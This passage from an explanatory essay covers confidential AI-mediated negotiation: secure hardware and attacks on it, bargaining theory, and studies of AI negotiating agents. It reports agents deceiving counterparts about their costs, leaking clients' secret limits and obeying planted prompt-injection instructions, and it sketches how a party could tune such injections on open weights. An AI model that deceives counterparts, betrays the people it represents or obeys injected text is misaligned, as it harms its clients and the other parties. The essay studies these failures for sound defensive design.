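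Some attacks don't need physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD chips that can read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another that recovers data from protected programs. Anyone who controls the server's basic software, as a cloud company does, can carry out either attack.

The connection to the server can also be a weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can silently divert a connection. A's software would check a genuine machine and then encrypt A's position for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

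The hardware still makes spying much harder than on an ordinary server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, because the attacker has to install a device on the machine itself. For two companies negotiating a supply contract, such an attack would probably cost more than knowing the other side's limit is worth, but governments have larger budgets and more to gain. Neither A nor B should own the server, since AMD's design relies on whoever houses the machine not to tamper with it physically.

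### Agreeing on a model

Secure hardware can hide the go-between's work, but A and B still have to decide what an AI model should do with their positions. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose Trusted Capable Model Environments, in which the parties agree on a model, a prompt, what they may enter and what the model may output. For example, to find out which of two people is richer, the prompt would ask for a comparison, each person would enter a whole number, and the model could output only "first" or "second".

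Shumailov and colleagues set three requirements:

- The model must keep nothing from one session to the next.
- The parties must be able to verify the model, the prompt and the route that information takes through the system.
- The model must be able to do the task and must do it as the parties expect.

Their examples involve material that no simple formula could compare. Several research groups could enter descriptions of their unpublished projects and learn only whether any two are competing. A regulator could learn only whether a company stores customers' data unsafely, without seeing its code. An agreement-only protocol would need a longer output when the parties agree, because they need the terms as well as a yes. The program could reject any model output other than "no deal" or a contract in a fixed format.

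These guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, as Shumailov and colleagues accept. A cryptographer can prove that a protocol compares two numbers correctly, but nobody can prove that a model has correctly understood "core work", because the phrase has no exact definition to check against. The AI chips available when they wrote also didn't encrypt their own memory or guarantee that it would be erased, so operators had to isolate the machines and cut the power between sessions.

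They also tested how well a model could follow exact rules. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 small networks of points, each with a proposed colouring, and asked whether any two connected points had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the valid colourings. A go-between with this weakness would report "no deal" to most pairs who could have had one. The model is old and small by today's standards, so its score is weak evidence about current models. They also noticed that models wrote correct code for the check more often than they did the check correctly themselves. A model could therefore turn each side's wording into definite terms and leave an ordinary program to compare them.

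### Agreements between AI laboratories

Suppose several AI laboratories would each slow down their most advanced work if the others did too. None wants to say so first, because doing so could show rivals how far along it is or how much it would give up. Instead, they could each send their position to an AI model running in a trusted execution environment.

One laboratory might write that it would stop training runs above a certain size if all but one of the others did the same, provided that safety research is exempt and outsiders can verify compliance. It could add in confidence that it is eight months away from such a run, and that it can't accept terms that would put a particular rival more than six months ahead. The model would look for terms that meet every laboratory's conditions and, if it found them, send them to all the laboratories. Otherwise, the laboratories would receive "no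 deal" and the program would delete everything. With three or more laboratories, a willing laboratory wouldn't know which of the others had refused.

The idea is still a sketch with several unsolved problems. The model can't tell whether a laboratory is keeping an agreement. Laboratories could send it regular confidential reports, but they would need to prove the reports true. A laboratory might also misstate its position to see what result it gets, as the next section discusses. Laboratories with the strongest bargaining positions may prefer to keep using that advantage, just as powerful parties often resist binding arbitration.

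The laboratories would at least need to know that nobody could change the model's instructions later. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes a method for monitoring AI chats that would also suit this purpose. Two parties sign a plan, an open model carries it out inside attested hardware, and both parties must sign any change.

A neutral server would also be hard to find. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the three major cloud companies with suitable services, and all three develop AI models themselves. If governments were involved, they might not trust the chips either. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, published by MIRI, an AI safety institute, considers similar hardware for verifying limits on dangerous AI, and its author thinks the biggest problem is auditing the hardware.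 Asad and colleagues describe AMD's system as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. That would do little to reassure a government that suspects a foreign chipmaker of building in a back door.

### A mediator that leans one way

An AI mediator could favour one side without anybody intending it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that models from different companies had different biases in how they split the gains in supply-chain bargaining, and that the biases persisted when the agents exchanged offers without messages. The study tested models as bargainers rather than mediators, but a similar bias in a mediator would be hard to detect, because each side sees only the final terms and the program deletes the positions that would show whether the terms were fair.

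A and B can test the model for bias beforehand by giving it invented disputes, swapping the two sides' names, and checking whether the terms change. They can also require several models to approve a package. Even an unbiased mediator may not help much. *ProMediate* (2025) reports that AI mediators in simulated talks could improve the negotiation but didn't consistently increase agreement among the parties.

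Another option is to give each side its own model. In *Facilitating Agreements without Information Disclosure*, Bires (2025) describes two models that discuss everything their owners know but report back only a limited part of it. *NDAI Agreements* uses the same arrangement. Each side then has to trust its own model's judgment instead of a shared mediator's fairness.

### Whether agents speak freely inside

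*NDAI Agreements* models a negotiation in which the inventor's agent reveals everything because the hardware makes it safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested whether AI models behave this way. An AI model can't detect what kind of machine it is running on, so it has to rely on the text it receives.

Ten AI models each played an inventor's agent answering an investor's questions about ten inventions. Bottazzi and Park gave the models different information about security in each of four conditions and ran every combination five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored each answer from 0 (revealing nothing) to 1 (revealing the whole invention).

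| Information given to the inventor's agent | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a trusted execution environment | 0.303 |
| It is in one | 0.445 |
| It is in one, and an attestation check passes | 0.468 |
| It is in one, but the attestation check fails | 0.091 |

A failed check made all ten models reveal less, by 40% to 99%. The effect of a passed check depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each revealed about 71% less than when they had only an unchecked claim. On average, the models trusted an unchecked claim almost as much as one that passed a check.

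None of the agents was in a trusted execution environment, and the "check" was only a line of text, so a model that stayed cautious after the check passed wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The result is still a problem for *NDAI Agreements*, because an agent that holds back half of an invention gives the investor less reason to pay. A better design would have the inventor's ordinary software, rather than the model, verify the attestation before sending the idea. The agent could then be instructed to speak freely.

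But that may not be enough. In an earlier trial, Bottazzi and Park had AI models play Diplomacy, a board game about forming and betraying alliances, with and without a sealed place to negotiate. With sealed talks, the models formed fewer and weaker alliances and exchanged fewer messages. Bottazzi and Park had expected more alliances, and they suspect the models didn't understand how well the setting protected them. That suspicion led to the larger test.

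### Agents on separate devices

A and B can avoid sharing a server if each runs an agent on its own device. In Roy and Singh's system, each agent runs in a trusted execution environment on its owner's hardware. Before negotiating, the two agents exchange attestation reports, which takes 45 milliseconds. Each offer carries a cryptographic proof that it lies within the limits set by the agent's owner, without revealing those limits.

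Roy and Singh simulated insurance and purchasing negotiations based on two public datasets. In 150 trials of medium difficulty, their system reached an acceptable agreement 87% of the time, compared with 76% for a version that ran entirely in the cloud. Removing the secret check for whether a deal was possible lowered the success rate by 8 points. They say agents without the check waste time on negotiations that can't succeed. The check can't create a deal where none is possible, so some of the improvement may come from leaving those negotiations out of the count.

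Another component protects users from their own agents. Before an agent acts, a second model predicts how the negotiation would go and blocks actions that look harmful. It blocked 9% of proposed actions, and human reviewers judged that 87% of those would have led to a worse outcome.

Roy and Singh acknowledge that both the timing and the size of the agents' offers can reveal an owner's limit. One of the two hardware technologies they suggest, Intel's SGX, is also becoming outdated. Intel is replacing it with TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but De Meulemeester and colleagues have forged attestation reports on TDX.

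### Agents that give away their owner's limit

An agent can harm the person it represents even when the hardware works correctly. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models whose weights anyone can download on 1,435 negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and rental deposits. An agent counted as faithful if it reached a deal within its client's limits when one was possible, walked away when none was, acted within its authority and kept the client's secrets.

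The best model managed this in 75% of cases and the worst in 6%. A simple program following fixed rules managed it in 92%, so the tasks were achievable. Across all the models, 48% of the agreements broke at least one duty to the client. Most models were better at respecting the client's limit than at keeping it secret. Individual models revealed it in 2% to 80% of negotiations. In one negotiation over a credit from an internet provider, even the best model asked for $165 but added that its client would complain to the regulator if she couldn't get at least $145. The provider's agent then offered $145.

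These figures probably exaggerate the problem for the strongest systems. Liu tested no leading commercial models, turned off step-by-step reasoning where possible, and used a scripted opponent that exploited every disclosed limit. Liu points out that current AI opponents often fail to exploit these limits. But open models matter most here because, as Shumailov and colleagues note, parties can fully attest a model only if its weights and code are available for them to check.

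A trusted execution environment would not have protected the client in the $145 case. It can erase her limit from both agents' memory if they fail to agree, but it can't stop the provider's agent from using the limit during the talks. *NDAI Agreements* assumes that the agents bargain to an equal split, which the hardware doesn't enforce. Clients are safer if each agent submits its client's limit to a fixed pricing rule instead of haggling.

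Sealing the agents in also removes a safeguard in Liu's system, where agents could ask the client before accepting a doubtful offer. An agent in an agreement-only protocol can't do this without revealing how the talks are going, so its client has to foresee every important choice or let the agent decide. If clients could reject the final terms instead, either side could agree just to learn what the other would concede.

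### Planted instructions

When an AI model reads both sides' statements, either side can include instructions to the model. B might tell the mediator to treat A's demands as unreasonable, or to mention A's limit in the announcement. In some of Liu's negotiations, the opponent's message contained planted instructions, for instance to hand over a passport number as part of an automated check. Depending on the model, the agents obeyed in 5% to 57% of these cases. Open weights make such attacks easier to prepare, because B can try thousands of versions on its own copy of the model before the real negotiation. The program also deletes the evidence after a failed attempt.

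Restricting the output to a fixed contract or "no deal" prevents the mediator from quoting A's limit, but it doesn't prevent every leak. B could instruct the mediator to announce a deal only if A would accept less than 40, and would then learn something about A's limit even from "no deal". One defence is to have separate copies of the model read the two statements and turn each into definite terms, which an ordinary program then compares. B's text then can't affect how the mediator reads A's. But neither copy can suggest a compromise between "real protection" and "core work", because that requires reading both statements.

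In *AgentCrypt*, Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025) also protect data without relying on the AI model for enforcement. Ordinary software encrypts each piece of information so that only people with permission can read it. If a manager asks for Aron's salary and the agent fetches Aaron's by mistake, the manager receives an encrypted file and can't open it. In 914 test scenarios, the agents reasoned correctly in at least 84%, but the data stayed private in all of them.

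AgentCrypt's default rule lets people read a result only if they have permission to see all the information that went into it. Under this rule, neither A nor B could read the announcement of whether they have a deal, because it depends on both sides' secrets. An agreement-only protocol would therefore need an exception. Karthikeyan and colleagues allow exceptions for fixed tools that the parties approve in advance, each with its own rule about who may read the result. A and B could approve a tool that compares their terms and releases only a deal or "no deal".

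## Whether the parties enter their true positions

A go-between can keep a figure secret without knowing whether it is true. In the earlier example of the midpoint rule, a payer with a limit of £12,000 and a claimant with a limit of £10,000 settle at £11,000 if both bid honestly. If the payer alone changes its bid, to £11,000, it pays only £10,500. The claimant has a similar reason to enter more than £10,000. But if the payer enters £10,800 and the claimant £11,200, the go-between reports "no deal", and both lose a settlement they wanted.

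Economists call bidding below one's true value "bid shading." Secrecy does not discourage it and may make it easier, because a low offer can anger the other side if it is made openly, but not if it is sealed and fails.

### How much to shade

In 1983, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed how far each side's figure should depart from its true position. In their game, a buyer and a seller each submit one sealed figure under the midpoint rule. The buyer knows what the item is worth to it, v, and the seller knows the lowest price it would accept, c. Each thinks the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for £100,000.

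Suppose the buyer is thinking of bidding b and considers adding a penny. The penny wins an extra deal, worth v − b, if the seller's ask happens to fall within that penny. If the ask was already below b, the extra penny only raises the price, by half a penny. The buyer should stop where the two effects cancel out. If every ask from 1/4 upwards is equally likely, that happens when

v − b = ½ × (b − 1/4)

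which gives a bid of 2v/3 + 1/12. The seller does the same calculation from the other side and asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. Each formula is the best reply to the other, so neither side gains by departing from it.

A buyer who would pay £80,000 therefore bids about £61,700, and a seller who would take £30,000 asks for £45,000. They settle at about £53,300. But a buyer who would pay £60,000 bids about £48,300, and a seller who would take £40,000 asks for about £51,700, so they do not trade and forgo a possible joint gain of £20,000.

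With these two formulas, the bids cross only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. That happens in 9/32 of cases, or 28%, whereas honest bids would cross in half of them. The deals that fail are the least valuable ones, so the average gain falls proportionally less than the number of deals, by about 16%, from 1/6 to 9/64.

A rule that made everyone honest wouldn't necessarily produce more deals. If the go-between fixes the price at 1/2 in advance, neither side can change it by lying, so each does best to answer yes or no truthfully. If the buyer's bid sets the price, the seller has no reason to lie, but the buyer does best to bid half of what the item is worth to it. Both rules produce fewer deals than the midpoint rule.

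| Rule | Who shades | Cases that end in a deal | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, if both sides were honest | Nobody | 50% | 0.167 |
| Midpoint | Both | 28% | 0.141 |
| The buyer's bid sets the price | The buyer | 25% | 0.125 |
| Price fixed in advance at 1/2 | Nobody | 25% | 0.125 |

### A limit for every go-between

Also in 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can avoid such losses altogether. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller whose values are independent and private. The possible values overlap, so neither side can be sure beforehand that a deal is worthwhile. Under these conditions, no procedure can have all four of the following properties:

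- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Each side does best by following the procedure, provided the other does too.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money.

The theorem covers mediators, cryptographic protocols and AI models, however many rounds or messages they use. If a complicated procedure had all four properties, an honest go-between could get the same result by asking both sides for their true values and then carrying out each side's best strategy. Neither side would have a reason to lie, because the go-between would already be playing that side's best strategy. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to show that no procedure of this simple kind has all four properties.

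An outsider could remove the incentive to lie by subsidizing the trade, but the subsidy would be large. The buyer would pay the figure the seller entered, and the seller would receive the figure the buyer entered, so neither could improve its price by lying. If the buyer's value were 0.8 and the seller's 0.3, the buyer would pay 0.3, the seller would receive 0.8, and the outsider would supply the missing 0.5. The subsidy would average 1/6, as much as the trade itself creates, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy is enough. They also showed that, without a subsidy, no procedure can beat the midpoint rule's average gain of 9/64 when both values are evenly spread over the same range.

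The theorem doesn't apply if everyone knows a price that is sure to suit both sides. If buyers always value an item at more than £50 and sellers always at less, a go-between can just announce £50. In many disputes, the parties don't know whether such a price exists and use a go-between to find out.

### Telling a mediator the truth

A human mediator might try to improve on a pricing rule by persuading each side to be frank. Fey and Ramsay (2010) argue in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* that a mediator who knows only what the parties say adds nothing to what they could achieve by talking directly.

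In a version of their example, two countries dispute territory worth 100. Country 1 has a 40% chance of winning a war, which would cost it 10. A war would cost country 2 either 10 or 50, with equal probability, and only country 2 knows which. War is therefore worth 50 on average to country 2 if its costs are low, and 10 if they are high. Country 1 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Country 2 would accept a demand for 50 in either case, but would accept a demand for 90 only if its costs are high. Demanding 90 brings country 1 an average of 60, because half the time it gets 90 and half the time it gets a war worth 30. This is more than the 50 it would get from the lower demand, so it demands 90, at a 50% risk of war.

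Suppose a mediator asks country 2 in confidence what a war would cost it. If the mediator passes the answer on, a country 2 with high costs gets 10 by telling the truth and 50 by claiming that its costs are low. It therefore lies, as it would have to country 1, and the mediator has nothing useful to report. If the mediator would never use the answer, country 2 can safely tell the truth, but doing so doesn't affect the outcome.

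Fey and Ramsay extend this to every bargaining procedure in which each side can refuse a settlement, and to any mediator, whatever the mediator's bias or rules. They point out that Matthews and Postlewaite had found a similar result for sealed bids between two people. A mediator with independent information can still help. During the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan, the American envoy Robert Gates shared US intelligence and the results of war games, which suggested that a war would benefit neither side.

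They also reanalysed an earlier study of 688 disputes between states, which had found that mediation helped. When they separated mediators who only carried information from those who did more, the first group had no significant effect. This is fairly weak support for the theory, because mediators may be drawn to the disputes that are hardest to end.

### Keeping a strong party guessing

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, a mediator without information, money or power can make peace more likely. The results differ because the countries in this model hide their military strength, which affects what the opponent would get from a war. Fey and Ramsay's countries hide their own costs or resolve, which don't affect it.

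*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) turns this model into a game with simple numbers. Two players share 100. Each has an even chance of being strong or weak and knows only its own strength. A fight destroys 30. Evenly matched players then get 35 each, while a strong player facing a weak one takes all 70. Each player privately tells the mediator that it is strong or weak, and the mediator follows a published program.

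| What the players say | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 70–30 in favour of the strong player five times in eight, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Recommends 50–50 half the time, otherwise gives up, and they fight |

If everyone else is honest, a weak player gets 43.75 on average whether it admits its weakness or claims to be strong. A weak player that claims to be strong more often receives 70 but sometimes ends up in a fight that it loses, so it has no reason to lie.

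A strong player that receives a recommendation of 50–50 can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. The opponent is weak in three out of seven such cases. Fighting would bring 70 against a weak opponent and 35 against a strong one, for a weighted average of 50, so the strong player may as well accept. If the players had honestly told each other their strength, a strong player would never have settled for 50 against a weak one. Withholding the opponent's answer can't help in the same way when the parties hide only their own costs, because each already knows what a fight would be worth to it.

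If everyone is honest and accepts, the players avoid a fight in seven cases out of eight. But the mediator must keep its commitment to give up half the time when both players claim to be strong. If it always proposed a 50–50 split, weak players would do better by claiming to be strong. With these payoffs, this mediator also beats direct talk only in a narrow range, when the chance that a player is strong is between 40% and 57%.

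Lawsuits are often closer to this model than to Fey and Ramsay's. What a plaintiff hides about an injury affects what the defendant would lose at trial, so a go-between that keeps the defendant uncertain can be useful. A union's private willingness to endure a strike is more like a country's cost of war. However, Fey and Ramsay's parties talk before they bargain, while in Fanning's analysis mediation can continue during a standoff, as the next section explains.

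### More honesty but no more peace

Casella and colleagues had 144 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, play the game for money. In 20 rounds, players sent messages directly to each other before making demands. In another 20, they reported to a computer that followed the best program according to the theory. Players could see the program on a screen throughout. Each player had a one-in-two chance of being strong in half of the sessions and a one-in-three chance in the others, for which the computer used a different program. Participants also took turns as mediators, without a fixed program.

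The computer mediator made people more honest. Strong players usually said they were strong whether they were telling the computer or their opponent, but weak players were much more willing to admit their weakness to the computer.

| Chance of being strong | Weak players admitting it to their opponent | To a human mediator | To the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| One in three | 30% | 49% | 64% |

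Yet the players were no more likely to avoid a fight with the computer than when they talked directly.

Part of the explanation is that the program makes accepting a 50–50 recommendation exactly as good as fighting for strong players. If even one in ten weak players claims to be strong, a strong player offered an even split is slightly more likely to be facing a weak opponent, and fighting brings an average of 50.3, compared with 50 for accepting. Strong players should then reject every even split, and peace would fall from 88% of cases to little more than half. Participants rejected fewer than that, but enough to cancel out the benefit of the extra honesty.

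The people who made such choices had little reason to change them. A strong player who accepts 50 in this example gives up only 0.3 points, and a weak player who lies loses little or nothing. The program also allows several stable patterns of behaviour, some with much less honesty and peace than others, and nothing guided the participants to the best one. Peace also fell short of the prediction in the sessions with fewer strong players, although hiding players' strength was unnecessary there.

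Babcock and Landeo's settlement escrow did increase settlements in the laboratory. It may have been more forgiving than this game, in which a single refusal led to a fight, because participants could keep bargaining if their sealed figures did not cross. A protocol that works only if nearly everyone is honest is risky for people who have never used it.

### Proving a position instead of stating it

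Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that a party can state its value but not prove it. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022) considers parties that can also prove what they know, on condition that the other side does the same. The paper was published in 2023 as *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*.

Each party lets a computer program make its decisions, and each program can read the other. If the other program will disclose its owner's verified information in return and carry out an agreed plan, the first program does the same. If not, it discloses nothing and punishes the other party.

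DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each party expects, given what it knows about itself, to do at least as well as it would under punishment. These outcomes can include ones in which every worthwhile deal goes through. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges covers parties that can make conditional commitments but can't prove anything. Its outcomes must also give no party a reason to misstate its position. This requirement makes some losses unavoidable for Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer and seller. Verified disclosure removes the requirement because it prevents parties from misstating their positions.

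Their main example is a country that can't prove its strength without exposing a weakness. In a version with invented numbers, two countries are close to war over territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Country 2 would win with probability 70% if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that the army is strong, and it makes a single offer. A strong country 2 would accept 60, while a weak one would accept 20. Offering 20 brings country 1 an average of 44, while offering 60, which country 2 would accept either way, brings it 40. So country 1 offers 20, and they go to war if country 2 is strong.

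Country 2 could let in inspectors to prove that its army is strong. But the inspectors would also find a weak point in its defences, and country 1 would attack there. If that attack cost country 2 another 20, accepting an offer of 60 would leave it with 40. War is worth 60 to country 2, so it keeps the inspectors out.

Under conditional disclosure, country 2's program admits the inspectors only if country 1's program will leave the weak point alone and offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning. A strong country 2 then gets 70 without a war, and country 1 gets 30 instead of the 20 it could expect from fighting. A weak country 2 gets 30 instead of 20. Country 1's average rises from 44 to 46, even though it gives a weak country 2 more than before.

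The condition matters only because country 2 cannot prove its strength without revealing its weak point. If it could, a strong country would do so, and country 1 would conclude that any country that refused was weak. Secure hardware might sometimes keep the weak point hidden by checking all the evidence and reporting only the army's strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton think AI agents may face a similar difficulty, because an agent might have to reveal its source code or its whole neural network to prove one fact about itself.

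A reservation value is much harder to verify than a count of tanks, because it is a fact about what somebody would choose. An AI agent could prove that its owner had entered a limit of £12,000 without proving that the owner would refuse to pay £12,500.

Each side must also be able to read the other's program and be sure that it really makes the decisions. Reading the program may expose the secret it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the secret in a separate part of the program, or putting copies of both agents in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on something it shouldn't.

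Two programs that each wait for the other's decision could also wait forever. The programs in the theorem avoid this by cooperating only if the other program's code is exactly as specified, so even a harmless difference in the code would prevent cooperation. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a version in which each program simulates the other and bases its decision on what the other does. To keep the simulations from running forever, each program has a small chance of cooperating without checking. An opponent can exploit this, but if the chance is 1%, cheating can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

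Finally, the punishment must be credible, so Country 1 has to be willing to fight an opponent that won't disclose, even if a new offer would suit it better by then. The parties must also agree in advance which of many possible agreements their programs will aim for, and they may disagree about which is fair. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the scheme as an ideal standard and say that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems meet its conditions.

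### What AI agents say about their limits

Without such proofs, AI agents have to rely on what they tell each other. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain with copies of themselves over cheap groceries such as rice and bananas. In each of up to six rounds, both agents submitted a price and a message at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint as soon as the prices crossed. This is Chatterjee and Samuelson's game with repeated tries and conversation. In some trials, one agent knew both limits, while the other knew only a range containing its opponent's limit.

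Another AI model rated how truthfully the informed agents described their own limits, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helping the opponent even to their own disadvantage. Their average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one trial, a seller that would have taken $1.29 for a bag of rice described $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed agents were somewhat trusting, with average scores of 2.3 to 2.7 on a scale where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to believe them.

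Misleading the opponent didn't help, however. When a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller knew the buyer's limit but the buyer didn't know the seller's, the buyer took 70% of the gain. The less-informed side got more with all five models and in both roles, although game theory predicts the opposite. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed agents gave way to their opponents' extreme opening offers.

In every condition, at least 97.5% of the negotiations ended in a deal. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the buyer's limit was always above the seller's and the agents had several chances to correct a greedy bid. The honesty ratings cover what the agents said in conversation, so they don't directly show how much the same models would shade a single sealed figure.

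Training a model for profit made it less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the share of the gain it won. As a seller, it pushed the price up by 35–47% of the available gain, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72, although it was never rewarded for misleading anyone. In one version the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. When one model learned both roles by bargaining against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14 percentage points.

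False claims can also prevent a deal. Erdogan and colleagues describe a negotiation between a GPT-5.1 buyer that valued an item at 26.6 and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller whose cost was 22.4. The buyer offered 25. The seller privately calculated that this would give it a profit of 2.6, but told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer raised its offer to 26, the seller made the same false claim, and the negotiation ended without a deal.

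### Training an agent to hold out or to close

How much an agent exaggerates depends partly on what its developers reward. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025. In a third of them, no price could suit both sides. In the rest, the models reached a deal in 86% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and its role.

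OpenAI's o3 was the most aggressive seller. It opened at about three times its cost, then conceded quickly, and got the largest share of the gain and the highest rate of deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and did worst on both measures. With up to ten rounds, an agent can start with an extreme demand and concede if it fails. In a single sealed bid it could not, so o3's opening demands would have lost it many deals.

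Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small open models, first to imitate a stronger model's negotiations. In most cases this roughly doubled the small models' share of the gain, but it made them lose deals. When selling to GPT-4.1, the larger of the two closed 49% of the possible deals, down from 97%. Further training by trial and error raised this to 99%, but the model's share of the gain returned to about 40%, where it had started.

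They trace this to the reward. An agent scored nothing for its bargaining whether it sensibly walked away or accepted a loss, so it learned to close deals. When selling to an opponent it hadn't trained against, the smaller model made a deal in 6.5% of the negotiations in which no price could suit both sides. An owner who gives an agent a true limit therefore also needs to know whether the agent will respect it.

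### When agents know each other's values

If agents exaggerate because they can hide their values, showing everyone the true figures might stop them. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in a market that resembles blind bidding. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final, sealed price. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair traded at the midpoint if its prices crossed. In one condition, the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they knew everyone's exact figures.

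Exact figures reduced the total gain for nine of the ten models, sometimes drastically.

| Model | Share of the possible gain with rankings only | With exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The right buyers and sellers still met, but the buyers' bids no longer reached the sellers' asking prices. When given exact figures, sellers of every model raised their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers of all but one model bid further below their values. For example, a seller with a cost of 40 who knows the buyer would pay 90 may ask for 80, while the buyer, knowing the seller's cost, bids 50. The damage was greatest where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain, because both sides had more to divide.

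In another test, pairs of agents could talk while trading several kinds of goods. With two kinds of goods, exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gain from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%, but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds, nine of the ten models did better with exact values, because good trades were harder to find without them. Agents negotiating a complicated package may therefore need someone to know the details, even if it is dangerous for their opponent to know them.

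A mediator can fill that role. Erdogan and colleagues gave the agents' exact values to a separate copy of the model, which proposed an exchange that each agent privately accepted or rejected. On the 30 markets they tried, this method achieved close to the maximum gain. But the researchers supplied the true values themselves, so the agents had no opportunity to lie to the mediator. When the mediator received only rankings or no information about values, the agents did better by negotiating directly.

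## Whether the protocol ends a standoff between two opponents

Even a rule that rewarded honest figures would fail if both sides were determined to look immovable. The case for using an agreement-only protocol against this kind of bluffing has three steps:

1. A flexible party hides its willingness to compromise because conceding alone would expose it.
2. The protocol hides any concession that the other side doesn't match.
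3. Flexible parties will therefore say yes, and two of them will settle.

The first two steps are sound, but the third doesn't follow. When A accepts and B doesn't, the protocol hides A's acceptance from B, but A can tell from the lack of a deal that B didn't accept. In Fanning's analysis, A's reaction to learning this is enough to make the protocol useless.

### The standoff without a mediator

In the model, A and B each demand 75 of the 100. Each is inflexible with probability z, and only that party knows its own type. A flexible party can accept the remaining 25 at any time or keep waiting. Suppose z is 25% and a week's delay takes 2% off the value of any settlement, as in the earlier example.

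A flexible party that offers 50 openly has to accept 25 almost immediately. Economists call similar reasoning the Coase conjecture, which lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare explain with a monopolist. A seller that can't commit to a high price is tempted to cut it later, so buyers wait for the cut, and the seller ends up competing with its own future prices. B would likewise wait for A's next offer. Both sides therefore stick to 75 until one accepts the other's terms.

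As calculated earlier, A is willing to wait another week if B has a 1% chance of giving in during it. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, each side gives in at exactly this rate. If one side gave in faster, the other would never give in, and if it gave in more slowly, the other would give in immediately.

Only flexible parties ever give in. Of 100 opponents, 75 are flexible, and the number still holding out falls by 1% a week until only the 25 inflexible ones remain, after about 139 weeks. A flexible party's average is still only 25.

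### Why a perfect go-between changes nothing

Now suppose a mediator privately proposes 50 to each side at the start and announces a deal if both say yes. Assume every flexible party says yes. If A says yes and the mediator announces no deal, B must be inflexible, so A immediately accepts 25.

A flexible B can exploit this by withholding its yes. If B says yes, it gets 50 from a flexible A and 25 from an inflexible one, for an average of 43.75. If B says nothing, a flexible A mistakes it for an inflexible opponent and gives it 75. B can still accept 25 if A turns out to be inflexible, so its average is 62.5. Every flexible party has this incentive, so they can't all be saying yes.

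If the parties instead say yes only half the time, a party that said yes and heard nothing back thinks there is a 40% chance that its opponent is inflexible, while a party that said no has learned nothing and still thinks the chance is 25%. Fanning proves that this difference makes the arrangement fail, however often the parties say yes.

In the proof, a party that said yes must be facing an opponent that said no, so it will wait only if opponents that said no give in at 1% a week. A party that said no could be facing either kind of opponent, so it will wait only if opponents as a whole give in at 1% a week. Both groups will therefore wait only if opponents that said yes also give in at 1% a week.

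Every party that said yes is flexible. If 1% of those still waiting gave in each week, some would still be waiting after ten years. No flexible party should wait that long for an opponent that may never give in, so on at least one side, everyone who said yes must give in as soon as the mediator fails to announce a deal. If that side is A's, B does better by not saying yes and collecting 75 when A gives in. A's yes then never leads to a compromise, and the dispute goes exactly as it would have without a mediator.

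Letting the parties say yes later doesn't help. In the appendix to the published article, Fanning considers a mediator who accepts a yes at any time and announces a deal as soon as both sides have given one. With the numbers above, two conditions would have to hold:

- A party that has said yes will keep waiting only if 2% of the opponents that haven't yet said yes do so each week.
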